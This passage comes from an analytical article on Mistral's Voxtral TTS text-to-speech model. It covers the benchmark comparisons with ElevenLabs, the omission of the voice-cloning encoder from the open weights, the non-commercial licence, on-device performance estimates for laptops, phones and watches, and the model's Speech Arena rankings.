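| Arabic | 3.07 | 2.50 | 2.89 | 0.746 | 0.546 | 0.539 |
| German | 3.12 | 2.90 | 3.27 | 0.721 | 0.457 | 0.489 |
| English | 4.30 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 0.786 | 0.484 | 0.489 |
| Italian | 3.43 | 3.08 | 3.09 | 0.739 | 0.527 | 0.485 |
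| French | 2.83 | 2.90 | 2.94 | 0.587 | 0.339 | 0.378 |
| Dutch | 3.89 | 3.53 | 3.68 | 0.720 | 0.397 | 0.598 |
| SEED-TTS | 4.11 | 3.92 | 4.09 | 0.628 | 0.392 | 0.413 |

Slator wrote that ElevenLabs was comparable or sometimes stronger on automatic measures of intelligibility and naturalness. That is fair for intelligibility, but on predicted naturalness Voxtral TTS trails only in French and, against Flash, in German.

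Some of Voxtral TTS's leads in naturalness, as measured by UTMOS-v2, are small and may come from preference training, because Mistral used the same score to help choose the winning samples. In English and on SEED-TTS, Voxtral TTS scored higher than Flash only after that training. Its larger leads, such as the one in Italian, predate the training.

Speaker similarity is the most lopsided result. Voxtral TTS leads both ElevenLabs models on every test, and in English it scores 0.786 against 0.484 for v3. Preference training can't explain this, since it hardly changed the similarity scores. Nor does the gap seem to be peculiar to Mistral's method. *MiniMax-Speech* compared the company MiniMax's own model with an older ElevenLabs model, Multilingual v2, using a different speaker-recognition network, and ElevenLabs was behind in all 24 languages. Its score in English was 0.613 against 0.756 for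 MiniMax. (MiniMax is also a competitor of ElevenLabs, of course.)

It is harder to say what the gap means to a listener. A score of 0.786 doesn't mean the clone is 79% right, and *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) notes that scores from different networks aren't directly comparable. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) scored the same systems with two networks and often got different rankings. Mistral used only one network, ECAPA-TDNN.

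These networks also miss part of what makes a voice recognisable. Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, found that widely used embeddings mainly capture timbre and pitch range and largely leave out rhythm. *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (2026) points out that developers usually choose the networks for how well they classify two recordings as the same person or not, while people hear degrees of likeness.

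A clone can score higher than the real speaker for similarity to the reference audio. In MiniMax's test on the English part of SEED-TTS, real recordings of the speakers scored 0.730, while MiniMax's model scored 0.738 when it continued directly from the reference. This is probably because people sound a little different each time they record, while a clone can copy the mood and background noise of a single clip. Voxtral TTS also continues from the reference, so part of its lead may come from copying the recording as well as the voice.

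### Why Mistral trusts listeners more

Mistral argues that software can't measure how natural or expressive speech is, especially when the speaker should sound angry or happy. According to the announcement, judging this takes knowledge of a culture and its speaking habits. The paper adds that UTMOS isn't well calibrated across languages and correlates only weakly with people's preferences. While Mistral was tuning the model, stronger guidance also raised most of the automatic scores, but listeners found the speech less responsive to emotion in the text.

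An outside study by Girard and colleagues supports the point about UTMOS. Clips with higher UTMOS-v2 scores were less likely to sound human to listeners. The human actors also scored lower on UTMOS-v2 than all six TTS systems, although listeners found the actors the most human by far.

Mistral's other piece of evidence is weaker. Mistral finds it surprising that Flash beats v3 on most automatic scores while v3 does better with human listeners. But it never had listeners compare Flash with v3. It can only infer their order from how each did against Voxtral TTS when the emotion came from the text, where Voxtral won 58.3% against Flash and 55.4% against v3, a gap that could easily be chance.

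One automatic score, the word error rate, does line up with the listening test. In the five languages where Voxtral TTS won most often with cloned voices, it got about as many words wrong as Flash, or fewer. In the other four it got more wrong, by 0.30 percentage points in English, 0.77 in Italian, 0.96 in French and 1.16 in Dutch, and its win rate fell as the gap grew. Across all nine languages, the correlation between this gap and the win rate is −0.86, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation with win rate is only 0.35 for Voxtral's lead in predicted naturalness and about zero for its lead in speaker similarity.

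The comparison covers only nine languages, and the two tests used different voices. Annotators also can't have been reacting to wrong words alone, since one extra error per hundred words would leave most clips unaffected. The error counts and the listeners' choices probably both reflect how well Voxtral TTS learned each language compared with Flash. If so, the count of wrong words predicted listeners' choices better than the two scores designed to measure how a voice sounds.

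## What the downloadable weights contain and what they leave out

Mistral's best results came from cloned voices, but the version of Voxtral TTS on Hugging Face can't clone a voice. It contains the backbone, the flow-matching network, the codec's decoder and 20 preset voices. Mistral left out the codec's encoder.

### The files

The download is 8.04 GB, according to Mistral's file list. A single 8 GB file holds the parameters. The rest is a folder with the voices, a few small files and a 14.9 MB tokenizer, which splits the text into tokens.

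The parameters are in BF16, a two-byte number format, so the complete model, with about 4.1 billion parameters, would need about 8.2 GB. Mistral's announcement describes the codec as symmetric, so the encoder probably has about half of the codec's parameters, or 0.3 GB. That is less than 4% of the complete model, so Mistral is unlikely to have left the encoder out to save space.

Each preset voice is an embedding, a set of numbers that replaces reference audio in the model's input. *Voxtral TTS Q4 GGUF* puts each voice at roughly 50 to 200 KB, so all 20 fit in about 4 MB. They cover the nine languages, and some have names that indicate a mood, such as "cheerful_female".

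### Why cloning fails

Only the encoder can turn a recording into the tokens that the backbone needs, since the decoder works in the other direction. Another codec's encoder wouldn't help, because each codec learns its own meaning for every token. Mistral's paper describes the encoder's design, but the encoder can't produce the right tokens without its trained parameters.

vLLM's guide to the model describes what happens when a user supplies reference audio anyway. The program stops and reports that the step "requires encoder weights which are not available in the open-source checkpoint". (A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters.) The guide recommends the preset voices instead.

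vLLM-Omni's documentation still includes a command for cloning with Voxtral TTS, under the label "capability gated upstream". In other words, the restriction comes from Mistral and not from vLLM. The software already has the code for cloning and would presumably work for anyone who had the complete weights.

Without the encoder, users also lose most of their control over expression. Voxtral TTS users request an emotion through the voice recording, a method Mistral's API documentation calls "voice-as-an-instruction". With the public version, they can only pick a suitable preset or hope that the text conveys the mood. They also cannot translate a talk into another language in the speaker's own voice, because that too requires the encoder.

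Mistral's cloning test against ElevenLabs and its automatic scores all used reference recordings, so outside researchers can repeat them only through Mistral's own service. The comparison between Voxtral Codec and Mimi is even harder to check, because it starts with encoding real speech. With the public files, researchers can measure speed and count wrong words with a preset voice, as SGLang-Omni's developers did.

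### How Mistral and the press described the release

Mistral's announcement advertises voice cloning from three seconds of audio. Near the end, it offers "a model with several reference voices" as open weights. This is accurate, but a reader could easily miss that the downloadable model has only those voices. The introduction to Mistral's paper also presents the three-second voice prompts and the 68.4% win rate for cloning as features of Voxtral TTS, without distinguishing the public version from the complete one.

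Mistral's model card, the page that accompanies the download, is more confusing because it lists "easy adaptation to new voices" among the key features but then refers readers to Mistral's AI Studio for "voice customization". Mistral AI's *Speech intelligence that passes the human test*, a product page, advertises three-second cloning alongside the option to download the weights and self-host the model. It also promises "full control over every component in the pipeline", which the public download doesn't provide.

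Unsurprisingly, some of the coverage was wrong. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI just released a text-to-speech model it says beats ElevenLabs* (2026) reported that Mistral was "releasing the full model weights" and that companies could run the model without sending any audio to a third party. The headline of The Decoder's *Mistral's first open-weight TTS model Voxtral clones voices* described the open-weight model as able to clone voices. The introduction to Latent Space's podcast described Voxtral TTS as basically an open-weight model at ElevenLabs' level and cited the 68.4% win rate, which doesn't apply to the open weights because Mistral measured it with cloned voices.

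Other outlets were more careful. SiliconANGLE mentioned that the open model came with several reference voices, and Slator reported that it was limited to fixed voices.

### Possible motives

Neither the announcement nor the model card gives a reason for the omission. A host of the podcast raised related topics twice. After Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist and co-founder, introduced the release, the host asked about "the decision factor", and the only answer in the transcript is "It's a good question." Later, the host asked how important voice cloning was and mentioned the possibility of cloning a famous person.

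Reddy replied that the main use was to give each company its own voice, suited to its brand and its "safety considerations". Reddy was talking about how a healthcare assistant's voice should differ from a customer-support bot's, not explaining why the encoder is missing.

Safety is a plausible motive for withholding the encoder. With it, people could use their own computers to clone any voice they had a recording of, and Mistral couldn't detect or stop them. On its own service, Mistral can at least close an account. However, it also sells cloning from two or three seconds of audio to its API customers, and a company that withheld a component to prevent fraud would have good reason to say so publicly.

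Mistral may also have a commercial motive for the omission. Businesses that want a distinctive voice need cloning, and the model card directs them to Mistral's platform. VentureBeat's reporter saw free weights in general as a way to attract developers to Mistral's paid services.

But the licence already forbids commercial use of the download, so a law-abiding call centre would need a deal with Mistral even if the public files included the encoder. Leaving it out mostly affects people who may use the download legally, such as hobbyists, and people who would ignore the licence. This slightly favours safety as an explanation for the omission, although Mistral may also have worried about losing revenue to businesses that ignore licences. It could easily have had both motives, and nothing it has published settles the question.

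### The licence and Mistral's explanation for it

The model has a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC 4.0. "BY" means that users must credit the source, and "NC" means that they may copy, change and share the material only for non-commercial purposes. A use is commercial if it is mainly meant to bring in money or a business advantage, whether the user is a company or a private person.

Mistral released its earlier open-weight speech models under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. The model card gives a reason for the license change, but not for the missing encoder. According to the card, the preset voices, which come from datasets such as EARS, CML-TTS, IndicVoices-R and Arabic Natural Audio, are under CC BY-NC, and the model "inherits the same license".

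This explains the restriction on the voices much better than the restriction on the model. The voices are about 4 MB of data in a separate folder. CC BY-NC doesn't require everything distributed with the licensed material to have the same licence, so Mistral could probably have put the 8 GB of parameters under Apache 2.0 and only the voices under CC BY-NC. It could also have shipped voices it had the rights to license commercially. It already offered its own preset voices to paying customers, though at launch these covered only English and French.

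The argument would be stronger if Mistral had also trained the model on those datasets, but the card mentions them only as sources of the preset voices. So the licence was probably at least partly a choice.

In Mistral's unfinished preview of the announcement, the closing lines offer "the model" as open weights under Apache 2.0. The published version offers "a model with several reference voices" under CC BY-NC 4.0. Perhaps Mistral decided on both restrictions shortly before the release. But the preview also has "XXX" where the price should be, so someone may just have copied the licence line from an earlier Voxtral announcement.

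The licence leaves Mistral with little competition in hosting its own model. When a company publishes weights under Apache 2.0, other companies can run the model on their servers and sell access, often at a lower price. The Hugging Face model card for Voxtral TTS listed no outside provider and showed 30 requests for one.

### A researcher, a hobbyist and a call centre

| User | Public download with preset voices | A voice of their own |
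|---|---|---|
| University researcher | Allowed | Through Mistral's service |
| Hobbyist who earns nothing from the result | Allowed | Through Mistral's service |
| Hobbyist who sells the result | Probably not allowed | Through Mistral's service |
| Company running a call centre | Not allowed | Through Mistral's service or a separate contract |

A university researcher can analyze the network's components, compress it, measure its errors and publish a modified version, as long as they credit Mistral and their purposes are non-commercial. It is less clear whether companies can do the same research, since a lab that tests the model to build a product is arguably seeking a commercial advantage.

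The licence lets a hobbyist use a preset voice to turn a free blog into audio. Putting that audio in videos that earn advertising money is probably commercial use. The licence doesn't mention the output of AI models, and it isn't obvious that generated speech counts as a copy or adaptation of the parameters. But running the model to make something for sale is still a commercial use of it.

The licence doesn't allow a call centre to use the download to answer customers, even if the calls are free, because the calls serve the business. Yet the model card presents the download as suitable for "production voice agents" and recommends it for call centres. The licence also rules out nearly all the other business uses on the card, such as manufacturing and logistics. Public services may be an exception, since a town council that reads out its opening hours over the phone isn't trying to make money.

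If the call centre uses Mistral's API instead, it can save a cloned voice for later use or send a short recording with each request, but the delay is longer. Mistral's API documentation lists a processing time of about 90 milliseconds, and a wait for the first sound of about 0.8 seconds in an uncompressed format or about three seconds in MP3. With 0.8 seconds for speech and Voxtral Realtime's 480 milliseconds for transcription, a caller waits about 1.3 seconds, plus the time the language model takes to write the reply. A company with its own H200 and the complete weights could avoid much of that wait.

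### Complaints and the enterprise route

Developers on Reddit and other forums complained mainly about the missing voice customisation, according to Slator. They also criticised the licence as more restrictive than those of the earlier Voxtral models, and some doubted Mistral's comparisons with ElevenLabs. The first complaint seems fair, because Mistral had promoted Voxtral TTS with its cloning results. Developers who had used the earlier Apache-licensed models also had good reason to expect the same terms again.

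Mistral offers large customers direct help, though it described this help at the launch and not in response to the complaints. Stock told VentureBeat that Mistral would give companies the weights and help adapt them. On the podcast, Lample said Mistral's engineers install models on a customer's own servers or private cloud and train them further on the customer's data. Mistral's product page also offers custom deployments, model training and dedicated support.

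These offers leave some gaps. Stock didn't say whether "the weights" include the encoder. A contract could work without it if Mistral prepared the customer's voice and delivered it as another preset, but the customer would then have to ask Mistral for every new voice. Further training wasn't ready at launch, though Reddy said on the podcast that Mistral's customisation platform would support text-to-speech "soon". A negotiated contract is also a poor substitute for a downloadable file for a hobbyist or a two-person company.

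### The label "open-weight voice-cloning model"

The downloadable version of Voxtral TTS can't clone voices, although the label "open-weight voice-cloning model" suggests that it can. Each part of the label is correct separately. The model is open-weight in the usual sense because anyone can download its parameters, though some are missing and the licence is restrictive. It can also clone voices when it runs on Mistral's servers. An accurate label for the download would be "open-weight text-to-speech model with preset voices".

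The distinction matters because other developers do publish weights that can clone a voice. vLLM-Omni's documentation covers ten text-to-speech models, and eight of them can clone a voice from a recording with the public weights. These eight include Fish Speech S2 Pro, which has about four billion parameters, like Voxtral TTS. MOSS-TTS-Nano, with only 0.1 billion, has no preset voices and requires a recording for every request, which makes it almost the opposite of Mistral's download. Alibaba published Qwen3-TTS in three variants: one that clones voices, one that creates a voice from a written description, and one with preset speakers, which corresponds to Mistral's public release.

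## Running the model on laptops, phones and watches

When Voxtral TTS came out, Pierre Stock told TechCrunch that it can "fit on a smartwatch, a smartphone, a laptop", according to OODA Loop. He told VentureBeat that the model needs three gigabytes of memory once quantized, works on any laptop or smartphone, and still runs in real time on "super old chips". SiliconANGLE was more cautious, mentioning modern laptops, mid-range graphics cards and, with high compression, some high-end mobile devices. Mistral's announcement doesn't mention phones or watches.

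### Why the official requirements are so much higher

Voxtral TTS needs a graphics processor (GPU) with at least 16 GB of memory according to Mistral's model card, and 24 GB according to vLLM's guide to running the model on a server, *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*. On an RTX 4090, an Nvidia gaming card with 24 GB, vLLM's software used about 20.5 GiB at its peak (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). The part that generates tokens used 18.95 GiB and the codec's decoder 1.55 GiB.

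The weights account for less than half of this. The backbone and the flow-matching network have 3.79 billion parameters between them, which take up 7.6 GB, or 7.1 GiB, at two bytes each. Most of the other 12 GiB or so is probably there to serve many users at once. A transformer keeps some intermediate results for every earlier position in its input so that it doesn't have to compute them again, and vLLM reserves memory for these results when it starts. In Voxtral TTS, each of the backbone's 26 layers keeps 2 × 8 × 128 numbers per position, so one position takes

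26 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 106,000 bytes.

The model generates at most two minutes of speech at a time, which is 1,500 frames and takes about 160 MB of memory. The spare 12 GiB could therefore hold about 80 such recordings. Playing one text at a time requires room for only one recording, so the unquantized model should need about 9 GB in total, including some working memory.

Mistral hasn't published an estimate for smaller devices. Its documentation has a column for the memory each model needs at different levels of precision, but the entry on the Voxtral TTS page is "N/A".

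### Storing a weight in 4.5 bits

Stock's three-gigabyte figure depends on weight quantization, which stores each of the model's parameters in fewer bits than the 16 used in Mistral's 8 GB download. Outside developers have since made smaller versions.

One of these, *Voxtral TTS Q4 GGUF*, uses a format called Q4_0, which divides the weights into blocks of 32 and gives each block its own step size. The format stores each weight as a whole number of steps between −8 and 7, which takes four bits. Suppose the weight furthest from zero in a block is −0.16. The step size is 0.16 / 8 = 0.02. A weight of 0.053 is 2.65 steps, which rounds to 3, so the model will use 0.06 instead of 0.053. Each block takes 18 bytes, 2 for the step size and 16 for the weights, or 4.5 bits per weight.

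If the developer had stored all four billion parameters this way, the file would be about 2.25 GB. But the codec's decoder is stored with 32 bits per weight, twice as many as in Mistral's own file. Assuming that the decoder has about half of the codec's 300 million parameters, the sizes are

- backbone and flow-matching network: 3.79 billion × 4.5 / 8 ≈ 2.13 GB
- codec decoder: 0.15 billion × 32 / 8 = 0.60 GB

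The total is about 2.7 GB, close to the actual file size of 2.67 GB. The decoder has only about 4% of the parameters but takes up more than a fifth of the space. The page doesn't explain this choice, but the developer may have wanted to avoid rounding errors in the network that produces the waveform, since no later step could correct them.

A second conversion, *Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603 GGUF*, comes in three sizes: 8.2 GB at 16 bits per weight, 4.3 GB at about eight bits and 2.4 GB at about four. The smallest is consistent with Stock's figure of three gigabytes. It is the default, and the conversion's developer expects it to fit comfortably on a computer with 8 GB of memory.

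The effect of the rounding on the speech is much less clear. The only published check of the 2.67 GB version is the nine-word sentence that Whisper transcribed perfectly, and neither conversion comes with a listening test. Hugging Face's *Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime Q4 GGUF* describes a version of a related model, Mistral's transcription model Voxtral Realtime, in the same 4.5-bit format. That version got 8.49% of words wrong on 647 English recordings, compared with the 4.90% that Mistral reported for the original. Both Voxtral models were developed from Ministral 3B, so the speech model could suffer similar damage. But the outside developer also wrote new software to run the transcription model, which may have caused some of the extra errors.

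Anyone could easily test a compressed version by repeating the Whisper test from SGLang-Omni's page, *Voxtral TTS*, and comparing the result with the unquantized download's 1.20%. This would show whether the words are clear, but not whether the voice has become duller.

### How fast a device has to read its memory

A model that fits in memory can still be too slow to run in real time. The processor's cache is far too small to hold billions of weights, so the processor has to fetch them from main memory again for every frame. A server can use each fetch for many requests, but a phone with one user can't. Sleeping Robots' *Running the MOSS-TTS Family on Strix Halo* describes this effect with an eight-billion-parameter model on an ordinary processor. Reading 5 GB of weights took up most of the time in each pass, and extra cores mostly competed for the same memory.

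The following is a rough estimate of the memory traffic for Voxtral TTS at 4.5 bits per weight, not a figure from Mistral. One second of speech has 12.5 frames.

- The backbone's weights take up about 1.9 GB, and the processor reads them once per frame: 1.9 × 12.5 ≈ 24 GB per second.
- The flow-matching network's weights take up about 0.22 GB, and the processor reads them in each of eight steps per frame, or 100 times per second: 0.22 × 100 = 22 GB per second.

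Real-time speech therefore needs about 46 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The small flow-matching network causes almost as much traffic as the backbone because it runs so often. With three flow-matching steps instead of eight, the total falls to about 32 GB/s. At the original 16 bits per weight, it would be about 163 GB/s, so quantization can make the model faster as well as smaller.

The estimate assumes that the software computes the two runs of each flow-matching step together. Computing them separately would raise the total to about 68 GB/s. The backbone's figure also includes a lookup table for text, but the software needs only a few rows of it at a time, so excluding the table would lower the estimate by about 3 GB/s.

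The table below compares the 46 GB/s with what some devices can deliver. The phone figures are calculated from the usual width and speed of the memory in such phones. A device with a speed below 1 can't keep up with real time, however good the software is.

| Device | Memory | Bandwidth | Highest possible speed, with 1 as real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI developers | 128 GB | 270 GB/s | 5.9 |
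| Recent flagship phone | 8–16 GB | about 68 GB/s | 1.5 |
| Samsung Galaxy S10, a flagship phone from 2019 | 8 GB | about 34 GB/s | 0.7 |
| Samsung Galaxy Watch 9 | 2 GB | 12.8 GB/s | 0.3 |

These are upper limits, and real programs can fall far short of them. A developer's message in Backlist's *DS4 running on DGX Spark (GB10 / CUDA), private branch for now* (2026) gives the DGX Spark's bandwidth as 270 GB/s. At that rate, the machine should be able to generate a second of speech in about 0.17 seconds. With the 2.67 GB version and eight steps, it took 1.61 seconds, more than nine times as long.

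### Measured runs on computers

The compressed model ran slower than real time on the DGX Spark, which has about four times the bandwidth of a flagship phone. Cutting the steps from eight to four lowered the real-time factor (RTF) to 1.24, and with three steps it was about 1.0. Halving the steps saved less than a quarter of the time, so the backbone, the decoder and software overhead probably took up most of the running time. The test sentence was also very short, so any fixed start-up time would raise the RTF more than it would for a longer sentence.

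Other software performs much better. *voxtral-mcp* is a small program that lets AI assistants such as Claude Code speak aloud on a Mac. According to its PyPI page, it runs a four-bit version of the model that is about 2.5 GB, uses about 3 GB of memory and generates speech at about 2.4 times real-time speed (an RTF of 0.42). Its developer recommends a Mac with at least 16 GB of memory.

The page lists Apple's M1 to M4 chips as suitable but doesn't specify which one the speed figure comes from. By the estimate above, running at 2.4 times real time requires about 110 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The basic M1 chip from 2020 has about 68 GB/s, which would limit it to about 1.5 times real time, so the figure probably comes from a newer or larger chip. Older Macs may still generate speech in real time, but with a smaller margin.

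The first sound takes about two seconds to arrive, compared with 70 milliseconds on Mistral's H200. Some of this delay comes from a default setting that makes the program generate about two seconds of audio before it plays anything, which takes 2 / 2.4 ≈ 0.8 seconds at the stated speed. A two-second delay hardly matters when an assistant reads out a finished report, but it would be annoying in a conversation.

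A laptop can respond faster with a comparable model, Breeze TTS 2, which has about three billion parameters. Hugging Face's *Vireo TTS 3B MLX mixed4bit* describes a compressed version of it. When cloning a voice on an M2 MacBook Pro with 16 GB of memory, this version ran at 1.12 to 1.21 times real time, produced the first sound after about 0.3 seconds and used at most 3.0 GB of GPU memory.

| Device and model | RTF | Time to first audio | Memory |
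|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark, Voxtral TTS, eight steps | 1.61 | – | – |
| DGX Spark, Voxtral TTS, three steps | about 1.0 | – | – |
| Apple M-series computer, Voxtral TTS | 0.42 | about 2 s | about 3 GB |
| M2 MacBook Pro, Breeze TTS 2 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.29–0.32 s | 3.0 GB |

Voxtral TTS also runs inside a web browser. *Voxtral TTS Q4 GGUF* links to a demo that runs entirely on the visitor's machine. Browsers limit the size of a single block of memory, so the developer split the file into six pieces of up to 512 MB each. A visitor needs no special software but has to download about 2.7 GB before hearing anything. The page doesn't list a speed for the browser version.

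### Phones

No one seems to have published measurements of Voxtral TTS running on a phone. By the estimate above, a recent flagship phone could generate speech in real time, but only if the software used at least two-thirds of the phone's memory bandwidth and other apps used very little. Using three steps would make this easier but would reduce voice quality by an unknown amount. SiliconANGLE's phrase "some high-end mobile devices" therefore fairly describes what may be possible.

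Stock's claim that the model runs on "any smartphone" is not realistic. Cheaper phones often have 4 to 6 GB of memory, and a 3 GB model would leave little for the operating system and other apps. His claim about "super old chips" also looks wrong for phones. Even the Galaxy S10, one of the best phones of 2019, has memory too slow for eight steps with perfect software. Stock may have been thinking of old server or desktop GPUs, many of which have several times the memory bandwidth of a new phone.

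### Watches

The smartwatch claim is the hardest to defend, and no one seems to have demonstrated it publicly. Samsung's *Introducing the Galaxy Watch9 and Galaxy Watch Ultra2* confirms that both watches use the Snapdragon Wear Elite, which Qualcomm presented in March 2026. Notebookcheck lists the Galaxy Watch 9 with 2 GB of memory and 32 GB of storage. The smallest version of Voxtral TTS is 2.4 GB, so it would fit in the watch's storage but not in its memory. Google's Pixel Watch 5 may have 3 GB of memory, according to a pre-launch listing that Android Authority found. That would leave about 0.6 GB for everything else.

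Speed is the bigger problem. According to CNX Software's *Qualcomm Snapdragon Wear Elite wearable platform offers 5G RedCap, WiFi 6* (2026), the chip uses 16-bit memory at 6,400 MHz, giving it a bandwidth of 16 × 6,400 million / 8 = 12.8 GB/s. At that rate, a ten-second reply would take at least 36 seconds to generate. Reducing the number of flow-matching steps wouldn't fix this, because the backbone alone needs almost twice the available bandwidth.

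Stronger compression wouldn't solve the problem either. At two bits per weight, the two main networks would shrink to about 0.95 GB and could fit in the watch's memory. But they would still need about 20 GB/s of memory bandwidth with eight steps and 14 GB/s with three, and no one has published evidence that the speech would remain acceptable after such heavy rounding.

Qualcomm's limits for its wearable chip also suggest that Voxtral TTS is too demanding for a watch. According to Qualcomm's *Snapdragon Wear Elite platform*, the chip supports models of up to two billion parameters, half as many as Voxtral TTS has. Android Authority's *Snapdragon Wear Elite is here* gives a top speed of ten tokens per second, while Voxtral TTS needs 12.5 passes through its backbone per second of audio, not counting flow matching.

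A watch could realistically run text-to-speech, but only with a much smaller model than Mistral's. According to heise online, Qualcomm names text-to-speech as one of the jobs for the chip's AI processor.

### Models small enough for a phone

VoicePing tested 18 text-to-speech options on the Galaxy S10 and a third-generation iPad Pro with 4 GB of memory, using 12 English texts. The table shows some of the results.

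| Model | RTF on the Galaxy S10 | RTF on the iPad Pro | Memory on the iPad Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device's built-in voice | 0.058 | – | 21 MB |
| Piper | 0.077 | – | – |
| Matcha | 0.135 | 0.084 | 211 MB |
| Kitten Nano | 0.387 | 0.368 | 193 MB |
| Kokoro, English | 1.133 | 0.621 | 833 MB |
| Kokoro, multilingual, 8-bit | 2.423 | 1.569 | 588 MB |

In VoicePing's test on a seven-year-old phone, Piper generated speech 13 times faster than real time, while Kokoro was slower than real time. Kokoro has 82 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as Voxtral TTS. Its result is more evidence against Stock's claim about old chips, although the test used only four processor threads, and software that used the phone's GPU might have been faster.

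The two Kokoro rows also show that quantization doesn't always save time. The 8-bit version used less memory on the iPad but took more than twice as long. The rows are for different releases of Kokoro, so they aren't directly comparable, but a processor often has to convert compressed weights back into ordinary numbers before it can use them. If the software does this inefficiently, the conversion can take more time than is saved by reading smaller weights.

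Newer phones run Kokoro faster. According to a description of the Android app VoxSherpa on CodeKK, Kokoro takes 20 to 40 seconds to generate one minute of speech on a phone with the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, a flagship chip from late 2023. It takes 60 to 90 seconds on a mid-range phone and two to three minutes on a cheap one. Piper needs about 5 seconds on the flagship and 20 on the cheap phone.

VoicePing didn't test how the voices sound, and a small model may well sound flatter than Voxtral TTS. But small models can still be easy to understand. Gradium (2026) reports that its Phonon model, with about 100 million parameters, got 1.00% of words wrong on the English part of SEED-TTS in May 2026, down from 1.48% in April. Gradium attributes the improvement to better training, since the model didn't grow. Mistral reported 1.23% for the full Voxtral TTS on SEED-TTS. The companies may have used different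 speech recognisers, so these figures don't prove that Phonon is clearer, but its result is in the same range with a fortieth of the parameters.

Phonon runs entirely on an ordinary processor and can clone a voice from a ten-second sample. MOSS-TTS-Nano, the 100-million-parameter model that needs a recording for every request, also runs without a GPU. In Sleeping Robots' test, it generated 4.4 seconds of speech in 1.35 seconds using four processor threads. Another small model, Pocket TTS, used 0.355 GB of memory and had an RTF of 0.338 on an Apple M3 Max, according to its Hugging Face page.

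The smallest models could probably fit on a watch. Picovoice's *Text-to-Speech Benchmark* lists the company's Orca model at 7 MB, with a peak memory use of 29 MB, about a hundredth of what Voxtral TTS needs after quantization. Picovoice ran the comparison itself, and Orca came first, but customers can easily check the memory figures.

### What local speech gains and costs

A local copy works without a connection. Software Mansion, which makes tools for running AI models inside phone apps, points out that speech from a server fails in the subway, on flights and in rural areas. A local copy also keeps the text on the device, which matters if a program reads out medical letters or private messages.

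Running the model locally also avoids a fee per character. Mistral's API would charge $8 to turn a book of 500,000 characters into about 11 hours of speech. A Mac running at 2.4 times real time could generate the same audio for free in a little under five hours. But the licence allows only non-commercial use, so a publisher couldn't save money this way. A hobbyist may find it easier to pay the $8 than to tie up a laptop for an afternoon.

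On a phone, the main concerns would be battery life and heat. No one seems to have measured either for Voxtral TTS, but battery life can be roughly estimated. If moving one bit from memory takes about 5 picojoules, a plausible figure for phone memory, then reading the 46 GB (368 billion bits) needed for each second of speech takes about 1.8 joules. A 5,000 mAh phone battery holds about 69,000 joules, enough for roughly ten hours of speech if the phone did nothing but read weights. The arithmetic, the screen and other uses would shorten this considerably. The larger version of the Galaxy Watch 9 has a 445 mAh battery, which would last less than an hour under the same assumptions.

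Short replies would therefore hardly affect a phone's battery, but an audiobook would drain it. Phones have no fans and slow their processors down when they get hot, so a phone that can barely generate speech in real time at the start of a chapter might fall behind playback before the end.

Local users are also limited to the 20 preset voices. Someone who has lost their voice to illness can't use Mistral's download to recreate it on a laptop, however fast the laptop is. Breeze TTS 2 or MOSS-TTS-Nano would be a better choice, because both can copy a voice from a recording on the user's own machine.

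## How independent rankings placed the model during 2026

Mistral's listening tests compared Voxtral TTS with only three models, none of them downloadable. The Speech Arena, a ranking run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, listed 92 text-to-speech models in early August 2026. It ranked Voxtral TTS 38th overall and third among the 15 models with open weights.

### How the Speech Arena works

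A listener plays two clips of the same text, from different models, and picks the one that sounds more natural. The models' names stay hidden until after the vote, and the listener cannot declare a tie. The texts come from four areas (customer service, assistants, entertainment and knowledge sharing) and include difficult material such as strings of letters and digits. Artificial Analysis generates each model's clips once and sets them to the same loudness, because listeners might otherwise favour the louder clip.

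According to Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, most of the published ratings come from a paid panel. For English, its members are native speakers who live in the US or the UK. Anyone can also vote, but OfflineTTS's *TTS Arena Leaderboard 2026* (2026) is only partly right to describe the ratings as crowdsourced.

In the main ranking, each model speaks with its provider's own voices. Artificial Analysis picks up to eight per model, two for each combination of gender and accent (American or British), mostly the ones the provider displays most prominently. A second ranking, which began in July 2026, has all models clone the same voices.

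### From votes to ratings

Artificial Analysis converts the votes into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. On the standard Elo scale, a model's expected win rate against an opponent is

1 / (1 + 10^(*d* / 400))

where *d* is the opponent's rating minus the model's own. With equal ratings the result is 50%. A model that is 100 points ahead should win 64% of votes, and one that is 400 points ahead should win 91%.

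Artificial Analysis calculates the ratings by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. Suppose listeners prefer model A to model B in 64 of 100 votes, and B to C in 64 of 100. The odds are 64 to 36, or 1.78 to 1, in both cases, so A's rating should be about 100 points above B's, and B's about 100 above C's. The formula then predicts that A will beat C with odds of 1.78 × 1.78 ≈ 3.2 to 1, or 76% of the time, even if no one has compared the two.

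That makes it possible to rank 92 models without testing all 4,186 pairs. But an expected win rate is therefore a prediction from all the votes, and the actual result for a particular pair could differ.

Only the differences between ratings matter, so Artificial Analysis fixes one model at 1,000 and reports the others relative to it. In August the fixed model was apparently Zonos-v0.1, an older open-weight model whose rating was exactly 1,000 with no margin of error.

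### Third, then fourth, among open weights

Voxtral TTS scored 1,081 on Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* in June 2026. Two open-weight models ranked above it, Fish Audio S2 Pro at 1,117 and StepFun's Step Audio EditX at 1,115. Kokoro, the 82-million-parameter model that VoicePing ran on a 2019 phone, was just behind it at 1,066.

| Date in 2026 | Voxtral TTS | Place among open weights | Kokoro | ElevenLabs v3 | Highest-rated model |
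|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 1,081 | 3rd | 1,066 | – | 1,224 |
| Early August | 1,070 | 3rd | 1,055 | 1,173 | 1,229 |
| 26 August | 1,082 | 4th | 1,060 | 1,177 | 1,283 |

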